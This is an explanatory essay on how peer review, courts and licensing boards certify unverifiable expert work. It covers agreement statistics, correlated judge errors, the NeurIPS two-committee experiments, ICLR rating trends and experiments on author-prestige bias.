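# How human institutions certify quality in unverifiable expert work

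## Judging expert work when there is no answer key

Expert work is unverifiable when no test, proof or measurement can settle its quality at the time someone has to judge it. Scientific papers, grant proposals, court rulings and medical care are all at least partly unverifiable. Societies therefore build institutions in which other people, usually other experts, judge the work. Journals send manuscripts to referees, funding agencies convene panels, higher courts review lower ones and licensing boards examine doctors.

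These judges lack ground truth, a correct answer that is known independently of them and that someone can check their verdicts against. A teacher marking arithmetic has ground truth, and so does an engineer who loads a beam until it breaks.

A referee can redo a research paper's algebra and look up its references, but whether the finding is true may become clear only when other laboratories try to repeat it, years after the journal had to decide. Researchers can sometimes then go back and assess the referees' judgment. They will never be able to do this for the length of a criminal sentence. The law sets a range, and within that range no later discovery will show that four years was correct and five a mistake; there may be no correct length to discover. A doctor's competence does affect patients' outcomes, but some patients recover under bad doctors and some die under good ones, so skill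 shows only across many patients. A licensing board has to decide before the doctor has treated them.

### Credence goods

Economists found a version of this problem in repair shops. Phillip Nelson (1970) had distinguished search goods, which a buyer can assess before paying, from experience goods, whose quality becomes clear in use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter) gives clothes and wine, respectively, as examples. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use, or can judge only at great expense.

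In the standard example, car repair, the customer can usually tell afterwards whether the service was enough to fix the problem, but not whether it was necessary (Chiu and Karni 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). A car that runs again may have needed a new engine or only a turn of a screwdriver. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer 2006), the main review of the subject, opens with the folk advice to ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk. The old part proves that the mechanic replaced something, and a customer who knows a little about cars can see whether it was broken.

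The review also cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a physician or a physician's relative to undergo one of seven major operations. That fits the theory, since surgeons find it harder to oversell surgery to people who know medicine. But physicians' families may also differ from everyone else in their health and their willingness to have surgery.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer find that a market can keep such experts honest without outside judges if three fairly demanding conditions hold: customers resemble one another, using separate experts for diagnosis and treatment would be wasteful, and either the customer can verify what the expert did or the expert is liable for a failed repair. Chiu and Karni model customers who differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion, and find no equilibrium without fraud. But their customers can still refuse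 to pay if the problem persists. In 2006 Dulleck and Kerschbamer noted that in every model in the literature, the result or the treatment was verifiable.

Much of the work that referees and panels judge has no answer key, and when a referee approves a weak paper, no visible failure exposes the mistake. The referee's report is itself a credence good, meaning that its quality is hard to judge even after reading it. An editor who could tell a sound report from a careless one without expert help would have had less need of the referee. Evidence of how well referees and panels judge therefore has to be indirect, and most of it comes from comparing their judgments with one another.

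### Reliability, validity, bias and noise

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or parallel judgments of the same work agree. When different people make the judgments, this is usually called inter-rater agreement. Validity is the extent to which a judgment reflects the quality it is meant to measure. Referees who scored papers only by page count would be almost perfectly reliable, but their scores would have almost no validity.

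Judges make two kinds of error: bias, which leans the same way across many judgments, and noise, which is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same work. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare these to teams shooting at targets. A biased team's shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, while a noisy team's shots scatter. From the back of the targets, where only the holes show, anyone can see which team is noisy, but nobody can see which is biased. People who study unverifiable work are nearly always in this position because they have no correct answer to compare judgments with, so there is much more evidence about how often judges disagree than about how often they are wrong.

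Whether an error counts as bias or noise can depend on whether one is assessing a single judge or the whole court. A judge who is always harsh has a bias. If other judges are lenient and cases go to whoever is free, that harshness is also part of the court's noise, because it makes the outcome depend on which judge hears the case.

Noise also limits validity. If judges' errors are unrelated to the true quality of the work, the correlation between a score and that quality cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. A reliability of 0.25 allows a correlation of at most 0.5. Low agreement is therefore evidence of low validity, but judges can agree closely and still give scores that don't reflect quality.

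### Putting a number on agreement

Suppose two referees each vote on the same 100 papers. The numbers are invented.

| | Referee B accepts | Referee B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee A accepts | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Referee A rejects | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Referees A and B agree on 70 of 100 papers, but they would agree on some of them even if neither had read the papers. A accepts 40% and B accepts 30%. If each voted at random at those rates, on average both would accept 12 papers in 100 (0.4 × 0.3) and both would reject 42 (0.6 × 0.7), so they would agree on 54 by chance.

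Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two judges beyond chance. With p_o for the observed proportion of agreement and p_e for the proportion expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35. Zero is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is easier to understand in terms of disagreement. These referees disagree on 30 papers, about 35% fewer than the 46 expected by chance.

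Even specialists sometimes misread kappa. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) pooled studies of journal referees and found a mean kappa of 0.17. They interpret this as agreement on 17% more of the manuscripts than chance would predict, but it is 17% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. At the acceptance rates in the table, that means referees agree on about eight more papers in a hundred than they would by chance.

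Kappa can be low even when referees agree on most papers, if one verdict is rare. Suppose two referees each accept 5 papers out of 100, and only one paper is accepted by both. They agree on 92 papers, nearly all of them rejections, but kappa is 0.16. That low figure is arguably the right one for an author, since a paper that one referee accepts has only a one-in-five chance with the other. But kappa also depends on how chance agreement is defined. Cohen's version calculates it as if each referee accepted papers at random at their own acceptance rate. Another version that Vanbelle and colleagues describe calculates it as if each referee accepted half of all papers at random, which gives 0.84 for the same votes. Readers therefore can't learn much from a percentage of agreement alone, or from a kappa reported without the acceptance rates.

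For scores, as opposed to yes-or-no votes, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation: the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between works, not between judges. Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, write it as

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²)

where σ_b² is the variance between the works and σ_w² is the variance between judges' scores for the same work. If proposals differ with a variance of 1 and reviewers scatter around each proposal with a variance of 4, the intraclass correlation is 1/5, or 0.2.

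The correlation depends both on the judges and on how much the work varies in quality. Adding some hopeless proposals, so that σ_b² rises from 1 to 4, raises the correlation to 0.5 although no reviewer has become more careful. Bobak and colleagues had two raters score recordings of 311 medical consultations, drawn from three groups of patients, for how far doctor and patient made decisions together. The raters and the scale were the same for all three groups, but the estimated correlations were 0.82, 0.30 and 0.64.

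Selection, by contrast, can lower agreement among later reviewers. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026), a mathematical model of how judges' errors pass through selection procedures, calculates the effect for new reviewers who see only the work that passed an earlier screen. If their agreement would have been 0.34 across the whole pool, it falls to 0.27 when the screen keeps the top tenth based on one equally reliable review, and to 0.20 when it uses the average of three. Low agreement about finalists is therefore partly due to the finalists being similar.

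### Adding judges

The obvious remedy for unreliable judges is to use more of them. If their errors are independent, averaging k scores divides the scatter σ_w² by k and leaves the differences between works alone. Put σ_w²/k into the formula for the intraclass correlation, write r for the reliability of one judge, and the result is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

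reliability of k averaged judges = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, the average rating of four judges has a reliability of 0.5. Sixteen judges bring it to 3.2 / (1 + 3) = 0.8, and reaching 0.9 takes thirty-six. Each added judge raises reliability by less than the one before, so a high standard requires many more judges.

All of this assumes that judges' mistakes are unrelated. Often they aren't. Reviewers who trained in the same place may overrate the same fashionable method, and any number of them will go on overrating it together. (AI models' errors are correlated too, as Arbuzov notes.) If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ, the error of the average has variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]. The second term shrinks as the panel grows, while the first stays put. Setting the whole expression equal to σ²/n, the error variance of n fully independent judges,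 and solving for n gives the effective number of judges:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Twelve judges whose errors correlate at 0.9 are equivalent to 1.1 independent judges. If the correlation is 0.2, sixteen judges are equivalent to four independent ones, and adding more can never raise that number above five, because its limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

The two formulas share a denominator but use different correlations. In Spearman-Brown, r is the correlation between the judges' scores, and a higher r means a more reliable combined score. In the effective number, ρ is the correlation between the judges' errors, meaning what remains of each score after subtracting the work's true quality, and a higher ρ means fewer effective judges. Scores can correlate because judges perceive the same quality, which helps, or because they make the same mistakes, which does harm. Using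 Spearman-Brown means assuming that all of the correlation comes from quality.

One figure can leave out a lot, as two hypothetical fields show. In both, a single judge's scores have a total variance of 10.

| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from true quality | 2 | 0.5 |
| Variance from mistakes all judges share | 0 | 1.5 |
| Variance from each judge's own errors | 8 | 8 |
| Correlation between two judges' scores (r) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
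| Reliability of 16 averaged judges | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Effective number of judges among the 16 | 16 | 4.75 |
| Correlation of the average with true quality | 0.89 | 0.45 |

The two fields would look identical to someone who had only the scores, because two separate panels of sixteen would agree equally well in either. Yet the verdicts in field B track quality only half as closely as those in the other field, and adding a thousand judges would raise their validity only to 0.5. Arbuzov derives the general result that a bias shared by both panels raises the agreement between them and lowers the validity of each. Nobody can tell from agreement alone how much of it comes from shared perception and how much from shared error. Arbuzov also concedes that he has not estimated any of the model's bias terms from a real panel, so the size of the shared bias in human institutions is mostly conjecture.

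Judges who confer before scoring will agree more, but the increase in agreement doesn't show whether they pooled what they knew or followed the most confident judge.

### Five tests of the judges

Researchers can still learn a good deal without an answer key for the work itself. They have five main tests.

1. Have judges assess the same work twice, as in a study that Kahneman and colleagues cite, where software developers estimated the same task on two separate days and their figures differed by 71% on average.
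2. Change only the name on the work, so that any average difference between the verdicts must come from the name.
3. Plant known errors in a piece of work and count how many the judges catch.
4. Wait for later outcomes, such as a failed replication or a bankruptcy, and compare them with the original verdicts.
5. Compare judges who receive cases at random, as in a study of US asylum decisions that found one judge admitting 5% of applicants and another 88%.

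Repeat judgments and random assignment measure how much judgments vary, so they can miss a prejudice that every judge holds to the same degree. Changing the name can expose a shared prejudice, but only if the experimenter thinks to test for it. Planted errors give the researcher a small answer key. Arbuzov points out that separating a judge's noise from bias, and then finding what the judges have in common, requires repeated scores on cases with known answers. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than those authors make by accident.

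Later outcomes come closest to measuring validity, but they are usually incomplete. A funding agency can follow the projects it paid for but seldom learns what the rejected ones would have produced. Differences between judges can fill some of that gap, because a lenient judge lets through cases that a strict one would have stopped. Kahneman and colleagues give an example from child protection, where some case managers are much quicker than others to send a child to foster care. Years later, the children whom these managers had placed had higher delinquency, more teenage births and lower earnings. If chance decided which manager a child got, that is evidence that the quicker managers were wrong about some of those children, and did not merely disagree with their colleagues.

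## Scientific peer review: how often reviewers agree

In peer review, a journal or conference asks other researchers whether a piece of work deserves publication. At a journal, an editor first decides whether to send a manuscript out for review, often to two or three specialists. These referees read it separately, write reports and recommend that the editor accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Under single-blind review, the referees know who the author is but stay anonymous; under double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. The editor weighs the reports and decides. If the paper isn't rejected, it usually goes back to the author for revision, and the referees may then see it again.

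Researchers in machine learning compete mainly for places at annual conferences, which judge thousands of papers at once. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, describe the process at NeurIPS, a leading conference that they chaired in 2021. Authors submitted 9,122 anonymous papers by the end of May. More than 8,000 unpaid reviewers scored them from 1 to 10, and nearly every paper had at least three reviewers. In August the authors saw the reviews and had a week to write a rebuttal. The reviewers then discussed each paper and could change their scores. An area chair, who handles a batch of papers, recommended a decision, and 95 senior area chairs tried to hold the 708 area chairs to a common standard. At the end of September the conference accepted 2,334 papers, or 25.6%. An area chair can't ask for a revision and then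 reconsider the paper, as a journal editor can, so researchers whose paper is rejected have to submit it elsewhere or wait a year.

### Agreement between journal referees

In a meta-analysis of 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts, Bornmann and colleagues found a mean kappa of 0.17 for journal referees. In studies that reported agreement on scores, the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34, so differences between manuscripts explained only about a third of the variation in scores. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of two referees' scores has a reliability of 0.51, and the average of three has a reliability of 0.61.

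Even these figures are probably too high, because the larger studies found less agreement. The expected correlation was 0.40 for a study of 100 manuscripts and 0.34 for one of 500. Bornmann and colleagues attribute this to publication bias, because small studies get published if they find high agreement, but studies that find low agreement need a large sample to be taken seriously. When they gave the large studies more weight, the mean fell to 0.23. They conclude that readers should trust studies that report high agreement less.

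They found no sign that natural scientists agree more than social scientists do. Double-blind review did not seem to affect agreement either, but this evidence is weak because only three of the 44 results in that comparison came from double-blind systems. A third of the results also came from reviews of abstracts, which give a referee much less information than a full paper.

Peer review may still produce consistent decisions when two referees disagree, because an editor may know which report to believe, and reviewers who confer may settle their differences. The direct way to test this is to run the whole process twice on the same papers and compare the decisions.

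### Two committees, one pile of papers

NeurIPS has twice tested how often reviewers agree by having two committees review the same papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the 2014 experiment, which Cortes and Lawrence ran as program chairs. They gave about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. They split the reviewers at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees had the necessary expertise. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee. In total, 166 papers completed the process.

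| NeurIPS 2014 | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1%. If they had decided at random at their acceptance rates of 25.9% and 26.5%, they would be expected to both accept 6.9% of papers and both reject 54.5%, for 61.3% agreement. Kappa is (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613), or about 0.33.

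Before the results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, and Lawrence guessed 20%. The median guess in a public forecast was around 30%. The actual figure was 26%, so the overall level of disagreement was not very surprising. Most of their agreement was on which papers to reject, however, and people were alarmed that committee 2 rejected 21 of the 43 papers that committee 1 had accepted.

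The two figures are closely linked. If both committees accept the same share of papers, a, then

share of the accepted list that a rerun would replace = (1 − κ)(1 − a)

With a kappa of 0.33 and an acceptance rate of 26%, a second committee would have replaced about half of the accepted papers (0.67 × 0.74). Committees that picked at random would have replaced 74%. The estimate is rough because so few papers were accepted, and Cortes and Lawrence calculate that anywhere from 38% to a little over 60% of them could be accepted again in a rerun.

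By 2021 submissions had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers believed that reviewing had become more erratic. Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers, this time without telling the committees. The two committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), for a kappa of about 0.35. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%. The researchers found no sign that growth had made decisions noisier.

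Huang (2026) notes in *The Review Lottery* that authors had withdrawn 118 of the 882 papers after seeing the first reviews, and that the experiment counted these as agreements. Without them, the committees disagreed on 26.6% of papers, which lowers kappa to 0.31. Huang also warns that the figure 50.6% appears in accounts of both experiments with opposite meanings. In 2014 it was the share of papers accepted by one committee that the other also accepted, and in 2021 it was the share that the other did not accept.

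Many of the split decisions were on borderline papers. Area chairs could mark a recommendation as one they would be happy to see moved up or down, and counting those cases as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues later showed area chairs and senior area chairs the other committee's reviews. In 48% of responses, they said the paper had been borderline and there was no real dispute, and in 7% they conceded that the other committee had been right. Some disagreements were more substantial. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

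Some disagreement between reviewers may be unavoidable, because even people who know a paper thoroughly disagree about its worth. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people who had submitted several papers to NeurIPS 2021 to rank those papers by scientific contribution (*How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*). Co-authors of the same two papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author also preferred the rejected one about a third of the time.

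### Why a stricter conference is more arbitrary

The 2021 data suggest that accepting fewer papers would make a conference's list less trustworthy. Beygelzimer and colleagues used the area chairs' notes to estimate what would have happened at other acceptance rates. They report how far disagreement fell below the level expected by chance, which is equivalent to kappa.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would turn down | Kappa |
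|---|---|---|---|
| Only those picked for talks or "spotlights" | 3% | 89% | 0.08 |
| The actual list, minus doubtful acceptances | 16% | 63% | 0.25 |
| The actual list | 23% | 51% | 0.35 |
| The actual list, plus promising rejections | 34% | 43% | 0.35 |

Committees agree less on which papers to accept as the bar rises, partly because two short lists drawn at random from a large pile would hardly overlap. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also falls. A paper clears a high bar partly on merit and partly because its reviewers happened to like it more than most would. The higher the bar, the more of this luck a typical accepted paper needed, and there is no reason to expect a different committee to like it as much.

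A simple model gives much the same result. It assumes that each committee's average scores follow a bell curve and that the two sets of averages correlate at 0.586, as the final scores did in 2021. If a conference accepted half of its submissions, 30% of its accepted papers would change in a rerun. At an acceptance rate of 22.7%, 49% would change, almost exactly what happened. At 3%, the model predicts about 75%. The share of talks and spotlights that changed was higher than that, perhaps because the people choosing them were also looking for broad appeal, but with only three papers on both lists it is hard to be sure.

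Accepting more papers than NeurIPS did in 2021 wouldn't have improved agreement much either. Adding the promising rejections to the accepted papers didn't change kappa, and the share of papers replaced fell mostly because the list was longer.

### Which criticisms two committees share

Two committees can reach the same verdict for different reasons, so Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, compared what the reviewers wrote. They took 298 papers from the 2021 experiment whose reviews are public and used an AI model to split the reviews into single points and match them between the committees. The model found an exact match in the other committee's reviews for 12% of reviewers' points. The share was 34% when it also counted the same complaint made at a different level of detail.

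On average, a paper's seven or eight reviewers raised 27 distinct issues, and 81% of issues were each raised by only one reviewer. These figures depend on how well the AI model matched issues across reviewers, and any match it missed makes the overlap look smaller. Still, most of the issues an author has to answer in a rebuttal seem to depend on who happened to review the paper.

Liu and colleagues had an AI model check criticisms against the text of 101 of the papers, and points that both committees had raised were no more likely to pass the check than points that only one had raised. The text contradicted 18% of the concrete criticisms, such as a complaint that a citation was missing when it was there. The model read the published versions, so authors may have added some of the missing material after the review.

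Area chairs, however, were more likely to mention an issue in their written decisions when more reviewers had raised it. They mentioned 6% of the issues raised by one reviewer, 27% of those raised by two and 57% of those raised by three or more. They were not detectably more likely to mention correct criticisms than incorrect ones.

### A fading first impression at ICLR

NeurIPS has not published a third experiment, so more recent evidence comes from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, which makes its reviews public. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, tracked reviewers' ratings from before rebuttal and discussion. No paper went to two committees, so they fitted a statistical model to the ratings and used it to simulate what two committees would have decided.

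| ICLR | Reviewed papers (count) | Reviews per paper (count) | Correlation between two readings of a paper (model) | Accepted list that a rerun would keep (simulation) | Top-tenth papers rejected (simulation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 56% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 3.86 | 0.23 | 54% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 4.05 | 0.22 | 54% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 3.90 | 0.20 | 52% | 17% |
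| 2027 | 40,458 | 3.09 | 0.19 | 47% | 25% |

A "reading" is a reviewer's underlying opinion before it is rounded to a point on the rating scale. The simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest average first-round scores, whereas the real one decides after discussion. A "top-tenth" paper is one that would rank in the top tenth if a great many reviewers scored it, so this measure of quality includes any prejudice the reviewers share.

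Between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, reviewers of the same paper came to differ slightly less. The variance of their ratings fell from 2.27 to 2.05, which doesn't support the suspicion that overworked reviewers have become careless. Differences between papers shrank more, with the estimated variance falling from 0.73 to 0.49. Ratings of 8, a clear acceptance, fell from 12.0% of the total to 7.8%, and by 2025 about six ratings in ten were a 5 or a 6, just below or just above the threshold. With so many papers close to the threshold, ordinary differences of opinion decide more of the outcomes. If the papers had stayed as spread out as in 2023, the correlation between ratings would have risen a little.

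We can't tell from the ratings why the papers bunched together. The new submissions may have been mostly middling, or reviewers may have become reluctant to give an 8. The share of low ratings hardly changed, which is some evidence against the idea that reviewers became harsher overall.

The sharp drop in 2027, by contrast, came mostly from a new rating scale and missing reviews. ICLR replaced its six-level scale with a four-level one, and papers had about three reviews each instead of four when Arbuzov and colleagues collected the ratings in early November 2026. In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that deserved their place fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027, and noisier ratings accounted for only 0.7 of those points. With three reviews on four levels, a fifth of all papers tied at the cutoff.

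A month earlier, Huang had found no clear trend at ICLR. He used the final scores from 2017 to 2025 and estimated that two committees would have disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers each year. With the number of reviewers held at two, disagreement appeared to rise by 0.62 percentage points a year. But authors were withdrawing more and more weak papers before the decision, so the remaining papers were harder to judge. Including the withdrawn papers cut the rise to 0.21 points a year, too little to distinguish from no change.

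Huang also tested his method on NeurIPS 2021, where the actual rate of disagreement is known. With four reviewers per paper, the usual number that year, the method predicted 21.9% disagreement, and the actual figure was 26.6%. When he added some randomness to the area chairs' decisions, it predicted 25.7%. The test is lenient, because a model with reviewers about twice as noisy would also have passed. His estimates for ICLR are more likely to be too low than too high.

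The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in the final scores. They found one only in the first-round scores. Something between the first round and the last makes a paper's reviewers appear to agree more.

### What discussion does to the scores

At ICLR 2025, the recorded ratings that two reviewers gave the same paper correlated at 0.15 before rebuttal and discussion and at 0.33 afterwards, excluding withdrawn papers. Reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered 1.5%. They raised half of the ratings that had started more than 2.5 points below the others for the same paper, and lowered one in twenty of those that had started at least 2.5 points above.

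When two committees at NeurIPS 2021 separately reviewed and discussed the same papers, the correlation between their average scores barely rose, from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. If discussion brought reviewers closer to the truth, the correlation should have risen more.

Discussion can make the reviewers within a committee agree more without bringing two committees any closer. If one committee scores a paper 4, 6 and 8, the other scores it 3, 5 and 7, and each then settles on its own average, the scores become 6, 6, 6 and 5, 5, 5. The members of each committee now agree perfectly, but the two averages are still one point apart. Real committees also move their averages. Most of the added agreement at ICLR came from papers that the conference later accepted, whose reviewers raised their scores and so separated those papers from the rest. But whether a committee raises its scores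 may depend on who is on it, and the other committee holds its own discussion. Discussion can therefore turn separate errors into shared ones, which reduces the effective number of judges.

An oddity in the 2014 data fits this account. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. With harshness removed, shared quality and personal opinion contributed about equally, so two reviewers' scores should correlate at about 0.50. Cortes and Lawrence regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 they measured between committees. But a committee's score averages the scores of at least three reviewers, and averaging three should have raised the correlation to about 0.75. The measured 0.55 implies that individual reviewers from different committees would correlate at only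 about 0.29. One explanation is that reviewers on the same committee had influenced one another, and that this inflated the model's estimate of shared quality.

To isolate the effect of conformity, Arbuzov and colleagues simulated reviewers who changed their ratings as often as real reviewers did from the same starting point, but who learned nothing new about the paper. In the simulation for 2025, the correlation between reviewers' ratings rose from 0.15 to 0.26, about three-fifths of the real increase. The share of selected papers that deserved their place fell from 61.3% to 57.7%.

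The simulation assumes that discussions are this empty, so it can't show that real ones are. A good rebuttal can correct a reviewer's mistake, and since authors use rebuttals only to defend their papers, reviewers who honestly change their minds will mostly raise their scores too. The NeurIPS comparison is also flawed, because some authors put most of their effort into answering whichever committee had scored them higher, and for 50 papers they replied only to that one. This would have pushed the committees apart and may have hidden some real convergence. Nobody has yet measured agreement within and between committees, before and after discussion, at the same conference.

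### When disagreement is useful

Some researchers think high agreement is the wrong goal. Bornmann and colleagues quote John Bailar, who thought too much agreement was a sign of redundant reviewers, and Liv Langfeldt, who argued that a panel may disagree because it represents many views of what good research is.

The argument that referees can disagree and still judge a paper well is sound as far as it goes. Suppose a paper's quality is the sum of its rigour and its importance, which are uncorrelated and vary equally across papers. If a specialist judges rigour perfectly and a generalist judges importance perfectly, their scores will not correlate, but the sum of their scores will match the paper's quality exactly. Two such specialists would always agree, but their average score would correlate with quality at only 0.71. An editor who picks referees for different expertise should therefore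 expect low agreement and need not worry about it.

But this argument only justifies disagreement within a committee. If both NeurIPS committees had the right mix of expertise, they should have accepted mostly the same papers, yet half of the accepted list changed. With three or four reviewers per paper, one committee may have got the specialist and the other the generalist by chance. The argument also requires someone to combine the reviewers' different views. The area chairs Liu and colleagues studied left out about 94% of the issues that only one reviewer had raised, so a point that only the specialist noticed would usually have been lost.

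Cortes and Lawrence give another reason not to pursue consistency for its own sake. Reviewers will inevitably make mistakes, and if every committee made the same ones, a certain kind of paper would never get published. They found that the 2014 scores of accepted papers had no correlation with their citation counts seven years later (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One of these rejected papers had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

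When committees make different mistakes, an author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, and at least 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected that year appeared in other venues. But each attempt needs new reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the first round of reviews for ICLR 2027 took 188 working years, assuming three hours per review.

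## Scientific peer review: prestige, novelty and conformity

An author who is unlucky with reviewers at one journal can try another, but that won't help if reviewers everywhere share the same bias. Researchers have studied whether reviewers favor or penalize certain authors, whether they are biased against certain ideas and results, and whether they tend to follow other reviewers.

Of the effects of prestige, novelty and conformity on peer review, the best established is a bias in favour of prominent authors. The evidence on how reviewers treat new ideas is mixed, and whether they follow one another seems to depend on what they learn about each other's opinions.

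### Famous names and unknown ones

In *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) resubmitted 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments to the journals that had published them 18 to 32 months earlier. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. Only 3 of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through a full review, and the journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

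The experiment had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under prestigious names, so the rejections may reflect inconsistent journals rather than the loss of the original names. The journals normally rejected 80% of submissions, and if they had chosen at random, they would have had a 44% chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine papers. If they had been as consistent as NeurIPS, where a second committee accepted about half of the first committee's choices, the chance would have been only 2%. Either these journals were less consistent than NeurIPS or something counted against the papers, possibly the obscure names or the fact that the findings were no longer new.

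*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports an experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. The researchers randomly split reviewers into two groups, only one of which could see authors' names and affiliations, and sent each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. Using the blinded reviewers' scores as a measure of quality, they estimated how much an author's status changed the odds that a reviewer who saw the name would favour acceptance. Having an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook multiplied the odds by 2.10, a famous author by 1.63, and an author at a top-50 university by 1.58. In their model, an average paper with none of these advantages had about a 14% chance of a favourable score, and having an author at one of those companies raised that to 25%.

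These estimates may be somewhat too high. Two blinded reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so their average measures quality only roughly. If famous authors do write better papers, some of that difference in quality will look like an effect of their names. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw names favoured papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups may have differed in more than whether they knew who wrote a paper. However, reviewers saw names only in the conference software, not on the manuscripts, which may have weakened the effect.

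Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided having to measure quality by sending every reviewer the same paper. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper and received 534 reports. The cleanest comparison is among the 313 reviewers whose invitations named no author and who then received a manuscript listing Smith, Inoua or no author.

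| Name on the manuscript | Reject (%) | Major revision (%) | Minor revision (%) | Accept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.5 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 20.6 |
| None | 48.2 | 28.2 | 21.8 | 1.8 |
| Inoua | 65.3 | 24.8 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Reviewers who saw Smith's name were also more inclined to agree that the paper's information was new and that the data supported its conclusions.

In ordinary single-blind review, however, the invitation often names the author, and people can use the name to decide whether to accept. When Huber and colleagues put Inoua's name in the invitation, the people who agreed to review were more lenient than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. With the more lenient reviewers, Inoua's disadvantage relative to anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, though Smith's advantage remained. The experiment used only one paper and one very famous man, so a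 merely well-known author would probably gain less.

In the largest of these trials, the journal *Functional Ecology* randomly assigned 3,739 ordinary submissions to single-blind or double-blind review between 2019 and 2022 and sent 1,432 of them to reviewers, according to *Double-anonymous peer review reduces reviewer bias, finds a three-year trial* (2023). Papers from richer and more English-speaking countries got higher ratings and more invitations to revise when reviewers knew who the authors were, but did about as well as other papers when reviewers didn't know.

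Authors in rich countries got better reviews when reviewers knew their names. Fox, who led the trial, explains in *Double-anonymous review is an effective way of combating status bias* (2023) that authors from poorer countries got similar reviews either way. The advantage for authors in rich countries can still hurt others, because a journal that publishes a limited number of papers can favour some authors only at others' expense.

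### Where the effect is weak

Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate an abstract. They randomly varied whether its authors worked at a prestigious American university, a less prestigious American one or a less prestigious one abroad. Across all six fields, the average effect was close to zero, and the 99% confidence intervals excluded differences larger than about 0.3 points on a scale from 4 to 20.

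This is good evidence that a university's name doesn't automatically affect how scientists judge what they read. But an abstract is quick to read, nothing depended on the ratings, and Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might be larger in real reviews. They also varied only the authors' location. Smith and Inoua worked at the same university, so they were treated differently because of their personal reputations.

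Real reviews have produced weak results too. Tomkins and colleagues' preprint, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, describes a trial at the *American Economic Review* in which Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about equally well under either system, while those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were, whereas a simple preference for prestige would have helped the top authors most.

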